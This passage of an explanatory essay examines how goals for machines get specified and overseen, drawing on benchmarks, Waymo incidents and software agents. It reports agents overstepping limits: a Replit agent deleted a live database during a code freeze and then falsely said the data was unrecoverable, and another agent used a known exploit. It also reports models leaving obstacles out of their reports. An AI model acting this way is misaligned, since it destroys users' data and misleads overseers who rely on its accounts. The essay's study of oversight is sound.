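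The academics also tried giving programmers more detail. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at the military academy at West Point and had two weeks. One group had to enforce the letter of the law. Another received a carefully written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy. The academics concluded that programmers' interpretations can vary widely unless the legislature or the police take precautions, such as drafting a similar specification and testing the programs rigorously.

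They evidently thought a finite text could remove much of the variation. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that nobody can specify even a simple rule. It shows that people who write rules leave out decisions they do not know they need to make. Once somebody notices that continuous readings raise the question of what counts as one offence, a sentence is enough to answer it. The range from no tickets to hundreds also exaggerates how far people differ over a single instruction, because the groups did not all have the same instructions and none of the students had legal training.

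Each student had written a precise specification of how to enforce the speed limit. When somebody asked whether they would want to drive on roads where their programs enforced it, they all said no, except one who would agree if she could add a secret exception for herself.

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) studied teams that turned law into software. Even when a team included legal experts, poor communication meant that most of the tools produced incorrect legal advice and applied standards that were too harsh. The participants did not notice the errors. This is a problem for any designer who plans to find the gaps in a specification by reading it, since people who misunderstand the law when writing a program will probably misunderstand it in the same way when checking one.

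Two years after their ticket experiment, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that officials would be lenient and use discretion. Designers can build some of that leniency into a machine. Traffic-light cameras, for example, often allow drivers 0.1 or 0.2 seconds after the light turns red. But the article recommends that whenever a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should preserve or increase human judgement at another. This argument for oversight differs from the argument about goals because its main concern is that perfect enforcement would be harsh, even if the rule had no gaps.

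### Frame problems for language models

People in these experiments used a lifetime of experience to interpret a short text. In 2025, researchers began to test directly whether what language models have learned from an enormous amount of writing helps them with the frame problem.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested 12 models, one of them in two versions, on the relevance problem. The model acts as a city guide and receives ten facts about the city, for example that children are playing in the square, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, the trains are late and the mimosa is in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which facts affect the choice of route and which it can ignore. Then the path near the café closes, the visitor decides to take a train to a museum after the library, and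 the model has to revise its plan. Each model made five attempts without worked examples. Another language model, ChatGPT-4o, scored the answers out of 60 on qualities such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes.

OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Among the small models that anyone can download, the best scored about 28 and several scored close to zero. Oka takes these results as a sign that some models may be acquiring the abilities needed to deal with the frame problem.

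The test is too easy to support that conclusion. The prompt tells the model that some of the facts are irrelevant, and a model can go through ten facts one at a time. Dennett's third robot failed because it had thousands of implications to dismiss, and the care robot would have to find one entry about a dying man among all the nursing home's records without any hint that it should look. The visitor's city also has no map, so there is no correct route. The marks all came from a single grader, which was also one of the models being tested.

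In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) tested language models on the narrower problem of tracking what actions change. They took their questions from three existing benchmarks about stacking blocks, moving crates and similar tasks. In one question, the model gets a list of where every crate and truck is, followed by a truck's move from one depot to another, and must judge whether several statements about the crates are now true. Wu and Liu report that the models' mistakes were closely related to the frame, ramification and qualification problems. A model might lose track of a crate that nobody had touched (frame), overlook an indirect effect (ramification), or carry out an action whose conditions were not met (qualification).

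Their remedy, also called ProRAC, makes the model work more like a logician. It first extracts the initial state, the sequence of actions and the question. It then takes one action at a time, checks whether the action is possible, and writes out the state of every object afterwards. Only at the end does it answer the question. On the simplest benchmark, all three models tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, reached 100 per cent. Elsewhere the results were more mixed:

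| Model and type of question | Asked directly | With ProRAC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, effects of actions in the Mystery domain | 52.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, effects of actions in the Mystery domain | 45.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o, final state in the Visitall domain | 80.0% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, effects of actions in the Grippers domain | 84.6% | 59.6% |

The method relies on a person describing, in ordinary English, what each action requires and changes. The relevant conditions are therefore all listed in advance, as they were in Mycin's world of diseases and drugs. High scores show that a model can reliably apply a complete description if it works step by step, but they don't show how it would handle conditions that the description omits. The models in both studies are also several generations old.

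### Walking to the car wash

A better test of unlisted conditions began as a joke, which *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces to a post on the social network Mastodon. The post's author wanted to wash a car at a place 50 metres away and asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive. All four answers were to walk, which would achieve nothing because the car has to be at the car wash. The failure is closer to the qualification problem than to McCarthy and Hayes's frame problem, since walking is a good way to make a short trip unless one has to bring the car. Readers on the forum Hacker News had connected it with the frame problem.

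Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model may correctly answer "drive" to this question either because it has recognised that the car must be there or because it tends to say "drive" to questions of this kind. To distinguish the two, we can ask the same model whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that recognised why the car was needed will now say "walk", while one that was answering from habit won't change its answer.

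Li and colleagues applied this idea to 100 pairs of everyday questions. The two questions in a pair differ by a word or two, such as "lamp" in place of "couch", and the change reverses the right answer by removing the hidden condition. Let p_A be the share of answers that choose the more demanding option, such as driving, when the condition applies, and p_R the share that choose it when the condition does not apply. Their measure of understanding is

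S = p_A − p_R.

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always chooses the demanding option scores 0, although it gets every question with a hidden condition right. Ten models answered each question seven times. This table gives the results for four of them and for human raters:

| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
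| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a hidden condition, but in nearly a fifth of its answers to the altered questions it answered as though the condition were still there. All ten models made this mistake more often than they missed a condition, so an ordinary test would overrate them all. A test of a care robot could mislead in the same way. A robot that never moves anybody would pass every test involving a vigil, so the tester also needs to include nights on which a resident has simply fallen asleep in an uncomfortable chair to find out whether the robot recognises a vigil.

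Because the weights of seven models are public, Li and colleagues could measure how strongly each one leaned towards walking or driving. They varied the distance to a car wash, and to a coffee shop for comparison, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that applied the condition that the car must be at the car wash would favour driving there at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for the coffee shop, and the need for the car only lowered it by a roughly constant amount. Six models' answers for the car wash changed from "walk" at 100 metres to "drive" somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh model's answer was "drive" throughout, but its preferences followed the same curve, and its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away. The unstated need for the car decides the question for a person, but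 in these models it was only one factor alongside distance.

The results were better on their broader set of 500 questions. On the questions with a hidden condition, 14 models gave the right answer 84.2 per cent of the time on average. They did worst, at 61.5 per cent, when something had to be at the destination, as with the car. For other kinds of condition, such as a tool that cannot do the job or a shop that does not offer the service, the averages were between 81.7 and 93.3 per cent. Nobody had listed any of these conditions for the models. If step 4 means that machines will usually go wrong in unlisted cases, these results are evidence against it.

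Li and colleagues kept a pair of questions only if at least four out of five people agreed on each answer, and they excluded scenarios in which both actions were acceptable. This is sensible, because a model's answer can't be marked wrong when there is no agreed right answer. But the test therefore leaves out the cases that are hardest for control, where competent people would differ and the designer wants one particular answer. The human scores are also somewhat inflated, because the same people's answers determined which questions the test included.

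### Knowing a condition and using it

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, deliberately looked for failures by writing 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated and surrounding the flaw in each with numbers that invite a calculation. For example, someone might want to carry water with a slotted spoon, use a lighter 50 metres under water, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. When a strong model spotted the flaw too easily, they had the question rewritten to hide it better, so the results do not indicate how often models fail in ordinary use.

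Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, identified the flaw and declined to go along with the request in 54.8 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 per cent, and eight of the other models in less than 30 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but carried on with the request in 44.0 per cent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 13.5 per cent. Models that had gone along with a flawed request could often supply the relevant fact when the researchers asked about it separately, without the original task.

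Dennett's first robot had the same trouble, since it had stored in memory all along that the bomb was on the wagon. The finding also suggests that if the care robot checks each plan with a language model first, it should leave the temperature readings and the instruction to keep her warm out of its question. Those details might distract the model from a reason not to move her.

Prompts are a less reliable remedy than they first appear. Wu and colleagues report that a short additional prompt substantially reduced the failures. But every request in their test has something wrong with it, so a prompt that only made a model more suspicious would also raise its score. Li and colleagues found that one prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on questions with hidden conditions by 9 points but did not improve its ability to tell when a condition applied. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model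 they had planned to compare showed an improvement.

Adding text to a prompt can make a model's answers worse. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the car wash question together with a framework called STAR, which makes the model set out the situation and the task before choosing an action. With that prompt alone, the model said "drive" in all of 100 trials. When the framework was placed inside two long prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model said "drive" in none of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other, and only two of those six answers mentioned that the car had to be there. The experiment covered one question and one model, but it suggests that if we add a clause for each gap in a specification, the machine may follow each part less reliably, even though the specification covers more cases.

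Automated supervisors can fail in a related way. When Li and colleagues told a language model about the hidden condition and had it grade the answers, it marked nearly every correct answer wrong on questions where the condition did not apply. If a nursing home gave an automated monitor the rule "leave residents alone during a vigil", the monitor might flag the robot whenever it helped somebody out of a chair, even when there was no vigil.

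### Principles written for models

Companies that build language models also write down how the models should behave, but they cannot list every possible conversation. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) compares them to legislators, who cannot predict every situation in which courts will apply a law. Legal systems handle this partly with standards, which people learn to extend to new situations. Nay proposes training AI systems on legal texts and methods of interpretation, since laws have more democratic legitimacy than developers' ethical views. A model trained this way might also acquire legal experts' greater attachment to wording, which its designer would not always want.

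Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, acknowledges that it leaves many questions open. Where the constitution needs interpretation, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the document "the most coherent version of itself", judged by its text, its explanations and the company's broader intentions. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create biological weapons, but otherwise prefers good judgement to strict rules and tries to explain the rules it includes. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, similarly tells models to consider the intention and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording.

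Like the clause "subject to common-sense constraints", these provisions apply to every unforeseen case, but the model has to work out the answer from what it has learned about its developer's intentions. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, examined how much room this leaves for models to respond differently. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. In one, a user asks about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, which sets business success against fairness. The responses of twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

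Some of this divergence is intentional, because the companies want different things from their models, and the researchers chose requests that were likely to cause it. Disagreement among the graders is more telling. Three language models read OpenAI's Model Spec and judged whether responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The graders had the full text and the particular case, as a supervisor would, but still interpreted the text differently, so if OpenAI wanted one of their interpretations, it would have to specify which.

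The evidence that training on general principles carries over to new cases is encouraging. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan and colleagues (2024) taught OpenAI's models the text of the company's safety policies and trained them to reason about the relevant policy before answering. This improved the models' behaviour on kinds of request absent from the training data. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised from it well enough to become harmless assistants that expressed no interest in goals like gaining power, although the principle did not mention such goals.

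But in the same experiments, longer lists of principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm. A care robot trained to do what is best for the residents might well let a woman stay beside her dying friend and bring her a blanket. One general principle is unlikely to convey any view its designer has about whether the robot should also offer to help her to bed for an hour at three in the morning.

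## Systems in use: where instructions ran out and what supervisors did

Test questions show how a model interprets an instruction, but the answers have no real consequences. Some companies already run machines in uncontrolled environments with people on standby to help, and there is often a public record of what went wrong and who intervened. The fullest records concern Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which must report safety defects to a federal regulator. Several of its failures were also caught on camera.

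Like the care robot, a driverless taxi has a general goal, which is to carry passengers safely and lawfully. Waymo has turned a good deal of this goal into rules for particular situations, and when the software registers uncertainty about how to proceed, the car can send a question to a remote worker. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these workers respond to requests and do not watch the cars continuously. The software can use or reject their advice, so the car keeps what economists call the residual right of control. In February 2026, about 70 workers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The arrangement has the same weakness as a care robot that can page a night nurse, because the car sends no request when its software makes a mistake without registering uncertainty.

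### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars were already designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it should go. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and says they worked well in smaller outages. This time, the cars sent so many requests that the staff fell behind, and cars stood at junctions until they received a reply.

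The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, puts the number of stalled cars at more than 1,500. People had to go out and retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for emergency crews.

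This kind of oversight depends on cars getting into difficulty at different times. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs help once every two hours and each answer takes a minute. Then 25 requests arrive every minute, keeping 25 of the 70 workers busy. If 1,500 cars ask within the same minute, the 70 workers need more than 21 minutes to answer them all, even if no car asks twice. These rates are invented because Waymo doesn't publish the real ones. A Waymo manager told a city hearing that the company can bring in more staff as demand rises, but keeping enough people on duty to answer 1,500 cars at once would leave little reason to make the cars driverless.

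According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled taxis were also blocking others, so somebody might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

People outside the system raised the question of whether so many cars should still be on the streets, which no car's request would have done. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars' immediate removal after hearing that they were blocking emergency vehicles. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

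The instruction for a dark junction was therefore adequate, but Waymo had not planned for a large part of the fleet requesting confirmation at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The procedure for asking people was itself a specification written in advance for a smaller fleet, as the regress objection to oversight would lead us to expect.

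Waymo's main technical remedy was to rely less on oversight. It updated the software so that its cars receive information about regional power cuts and can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also revised its emergency procedures and staffing. A California law passed in 2024 had already given companies until July 2026 to provide a line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds.

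### Two rules about school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo designed its cars to do so, and also to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes how these two aims came into conflict. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users will do. With this software, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes inferred that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between late September and mid-November. There were no collisions.

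The specification did cover stopped school buses, so the trouble was closer to a conflict between two defaults, as in Reiter's example of Nixon, than to an unlisted exception. We could still describe it as an unlisted exception, since the aim of keeping out of a bus's way evidently lacked the clause "unless the bus has its stop arm out". Waymo settled the priority so that the cars no longer put moving out of the way above staying still for the bus. The case shows that people who write a specification may not foresee how its parts will interact, particularly after another part changes, but it doesn't show that the list was impossible to complete.

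Remote workers could have prevented these violations only if the cars had requested help, and a car that has inferred it should move has no reason to request it. The company's monitoring had picked up a car on 22 September that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then continued before the bus's arm had retracted. In October, engineers reviewed many past journeys to study a rise in such events and identified the cause. By 17 November, every affected car had new software. This is also ongoing oversight, but it works over weeks and across the whole fleet. It improved the specification for later journeys but could not undo the earlier violations.

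The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a morning in January 2026 when an empty Waymo came towards a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote worker in Michigan, who answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The Waymo drove past, as did five ordinary passenger vehicles.

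This was an isolated surprise, the kind that oversight ought to handle best, yet the supervisor turned a correct decision into a wrong one. The mistake was about a fact, since the law on school buses needed no interpretation once the signals were known to be on. The investigators have not yet explained the worker's answer. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the worker had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied an outdated picture. Half of Waymo's remote workers are overseas and need only a local licence, but this one was working in Michigan, so that can't be the whole explanation. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject a remote worker's suggestion, but this car accepted the mistaken one.

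In November 2026, the federal regulator began examining whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) says that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo finished updating its cars. The inquiry has not yet determined why. In the Austin case, at least, the software fault was only part of the cause, because a person had told the car that the signals were off. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

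Among these cases, the power cut confirms that oversight fails when many surprises arrive together, but the evidence that it copes with occasional ones is mostly indirect. In early 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week with about 70 remote workers on duty, which would hardly be possible if their answers were usually late or wrong. But Waymo has not published how often they are wrong.

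### A rolling roadblock

The Waymo incident most like the vigil happened on a San Francisco freeway in November 2026. California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it, perhaps so somebody can clear debris ahead. Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* how a Waymo tried to overtake the police and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked it.

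In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls encountering a traffic break for the first time, soon after moving to California. Hogan did not know what it was, but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car, assuming that an officer swerving with lights flashing did not want to be passed. Hogan had no rule for the situation, and the Waymo car apparently had none either, but only Hogan interpreted it correctly. This is evidence that step 4 was true of the software of the time and is false of people.

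The incident is weaker evidence for step 3, because traffic breaks are a regular practice in California, and a designer who had heard of them could have written "never pass a patrol car that is weaving across the road with its lights on". It shows that a well-funded company with years of experience had not got a common situation right. Hogan expects the list to grow in this way, "recall by recall", and mentions cases that may come next, such as a car losing sight of the officer whose hand signals it is obeying, or being waved through a red light by someone who is not an officer. One of Waymo's two November recalls was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

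The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes, a case Waymo had already identified. In July 2026, it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) because its cars could enter construction zones at speed. The cars sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. As with the school buses, each aim was sensible by itself. Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

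California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo soon stopped using freeways in the rest of the country, and when it recalled all 4,488 cars, it kept that restriction in place while engineers worked on a remedy. It had responded similarly in the spring to a fault that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a faster road. According to NHTSA, the interim remedy was to tighten the limits on driving in bad weather and update the maps.

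Here the overseers restricted where and when the cars could drive, rather than ruling on individual cases. The regulator could do this without knowing what had gone wrong in the software, but the restrictions stopped every freeway journey, including those that would have gone well.

### Software agents

Software agents are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. When an agent does damage, we need to know whether its instructions left something out or it didn't follow them. Only the first kind of failure supports the claim that a goal's application can't be fully specified in advance.

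The best-known incident is of the second kind. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose customers create programs by describing what they want. Lemkin wrote in public posts that the project was under a code freeze and that he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then told Lemkin the data could not be restored, but he found that it could.

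A more complete list of exceptions would have made no difference, because the relevant prohibition was already there. Lemkin was working with the agent throughout, but he learned of the deletion only after it had happened, too late to prevent it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent developing a program cannot reach live data, however it reads its instructions. More exceptions would not have helped with the agent in METR's investigation either, since it recognised an exploit as outside its intended scope and used it anyway.

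In March 2026, Anthropic described a closer parallel to the vigil, involving its coding agent, Claude Code. A user had asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same program. The user did not specify how old a branch had to be or which copies of the program the request covered. The agent deleted branches from the copy on a remote server, where colleagues may share their work. A careful colleague would probably have asked before deleting anything that other people might be using. To do the same, the agent needed only the habit of checking before an action that is hard to reverse, not knowledge of an extraordinary event. A designer can try to train that habit into the agent beforehand.

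A system can also fail at a general goal when no exception is involved. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in an office, with instructions to stock what employees wanted, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks that people had asked for. But it repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes for less than they cost and gave employees steep discounts on request, and by the end of the month it had lost money. It was clear how the goal of making a profit applied, without a separate rule against selling at a loss, but Claude pursued it badly.

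Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models, better oversight tools and a second AI agent acting as chief executive. The business did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of *The Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than 1,000 dollars, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The automated supervisor did not protect the business from this second group of customers. The experiment does not separate the supervisor's effect from that of the better models, so we cannot tell how much the supervisor helped even in Anthropic's offices.

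### Cases that leave no record

All these records exist because something went wrong. When a car deals sensibly with a situation that nobody listed, no recall or hearing follows. The most important evidence on step 4 is therefore almost entirely missing, because it is the number of unlisted cases that machines handle correctly without help. The 7,000 dark signals are a rare exception, and Waymo published that figure only because the power cut had gone badly. Even this figure is hard to interpret, because it does not separate the junctions that cars crossed unaided from those where a remote worker had confirmed the decision.

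Counts of incidents are also difficult to turn into rates. Waymo's 11 incidents in closed lanes took place over 40 days. At the four million miles a week that the company reported in February, its cars would have covered about 23 million miles in that time, or roughly two million for each incident. But the failure rate depends on how many closed lanes the cars encountered, and no public record shows even roughly how many that was. Eleven incidents would mean that the cars failed more than half the time if they encountered 20 closed lanes, but only about once in 1,800 if they encountered 20,000.

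Chance also affects what gets into the record. NHTSA opened its first inquiry into Waymo and school buses based on one media report from Atlanta. Records of failures also seldom include a comparison with people, although the cameras in Austin happened to record five other vehicles passing the same bus. Waymo reports 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers have. If that is right, its cars must cope safely with most of what they meet on open roads, including many things that no one listed. But the car that tried to pass the police did not hit anything either, and avoiding collisions is only one part of driving as other people expect.

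Supervisors' interventions are just as poorly documented. Markey's office asked seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles how often remote workers help their cars, and all seven declined to answer. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Waymo's cars ask for help once in a thousand miles, and so apply their general goal nearly always on their own, or once a mile, in which case much of their apparent competence belongs to the people answering. These possibilities have opposite implications for step 4.

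We can't tell whether a case was unlisted without knowing what the list contained. Companies do not publish their cars' software, and a recall notice gives only the manufacturer's summary of the fault. Hogan's view that the car had no ready rule for the roadblock is plausible, but perhaps Waymo had written one and the car failed to recognise the patrol car's manoeuvre.

### Approving and interrupting

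More is known about how people supervise software agents. Many agents ask for permission before they edit a file or run a command, so the companies that operate them can count how often users agree. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission requests.

A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, of which seven would do harm. A supervisor who refuses exactly those seven approves 93 per cent, and so does one who approves all seven and refuses seven harmless requests. To measure supervision, we would need separate approval rates for harmful and harmless requests, like Li and colleagues' separate scores for questions with and without a hidden condition.

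In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong. That may be right, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which give them more reasons to interrupt, and people who were unhappy with the agent may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

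On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Much of the oversight therefore happened because the agent was unsure, as when Waymo's cars ask remote workers for help.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept a close version of the argument in five steps. They write that designers cannot list every sequence of actions and every failure in advance because agents are built to be flexible, so people must judge what an agent is doing while it runs. Their main claim is that this supervision weakens the people who provide it.

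They describe several ways this happens. People who face one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they are approving. Automation bias leads them to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they are more likely to agree with the machine if they see its answer before forming their own. An agent can also produce reasoning, plans and actions faster than anybody can read them. Developers who supervise coding agents respond with shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

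Other effects take longer to appear. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. Operators get less practice as machines do more, so they are least prepared when a machine fails and they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is beginning to happen with AI agents. They cite studies in which people who used AI systems heavily lost skills or became less vigilant, and warn that someone who learns a new task with an agent may never acquire the knowledge needed to supervise it. Poor supervision could also perpetuate itself, because developers commonly train models on human feedback. If a tired user approves a bad action, training may reinforce that action in the next model.

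Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, studies of chatbots or users' reports about themselves. It gives good reason to expect supervision to weaken, but it does not measure how quickly this happens or how many harmful actions get through as a result. The effects also depend on how companies organise the work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that make people stop and think at important points, rotating supervisors before they tire, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them regular practice at the task itself. All of this has to be in place before a difficult case arrives. To recognise a vigil, for example, a nurse needs to have kept caring for residents herself as well as answering a robot's pages.

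Anthropic has tried to reduce the burden on users by having an automated classifier decide some requests for them. This avoids fatigue, but the classifier's decisions depend on what its designers wrote and trained into it, so it replaces some of the user's supervision with upfront specification.

### What reaches the supervisor

A supervisor can rule only on what she knows about, however attentive she is. Lemkin had to decide what to do about the deleted data after the agent had wrongly told him it could not be recovered. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it disclosed a milder fault of the same kind. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who receives a finished report and believes the file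 was there has no reason to ask how the agent managed without it.

OpenAI made oversight of Codex, its coding agent, more dependable by adding instructions that substantially reduced these omissions. The instruction "mention anything that prevented you from doing the task as asked" is general, but it is easier to apply than a goal like comfort, because an agent that has failed to open a file has direct evidence of an obstacle. The care robot has no such evidence during the vigil, so even if it reported honestly and completely, it would say that it was about to make a cold resident more comfortable.

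The power to stop a machine has a similar limit. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or an equivalent. Gardhouse and colleagues note that many agents do not count as high-risk, and that the EU has postponed the obligations for those that do until December 2027 or August 2028. They also consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. If no one is watching an agent, it will be stopped only when some event alerts a person or triggers an automatic halt, and somebody has to specify those events beforehand. Several of the companies that replied to Senator Markey had specified one such event. Their cars are often designed to pull over if they cannot reach a remote worker in time.

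A trigger can catch an unlisted case without describing it. The care robot's designer could have it page the nurse whenever it is about to move a resident at night, and that rule would cover the vigil even if the designer had never thought of one. But the robot would also page her before every ordinary move. If it moved residents 20 times a night, and a case like the vigil came up on one night in a thousand, the nurse would answer about 20,000 pages for each one that mattered, and she would need to read that one as carefully as the first.
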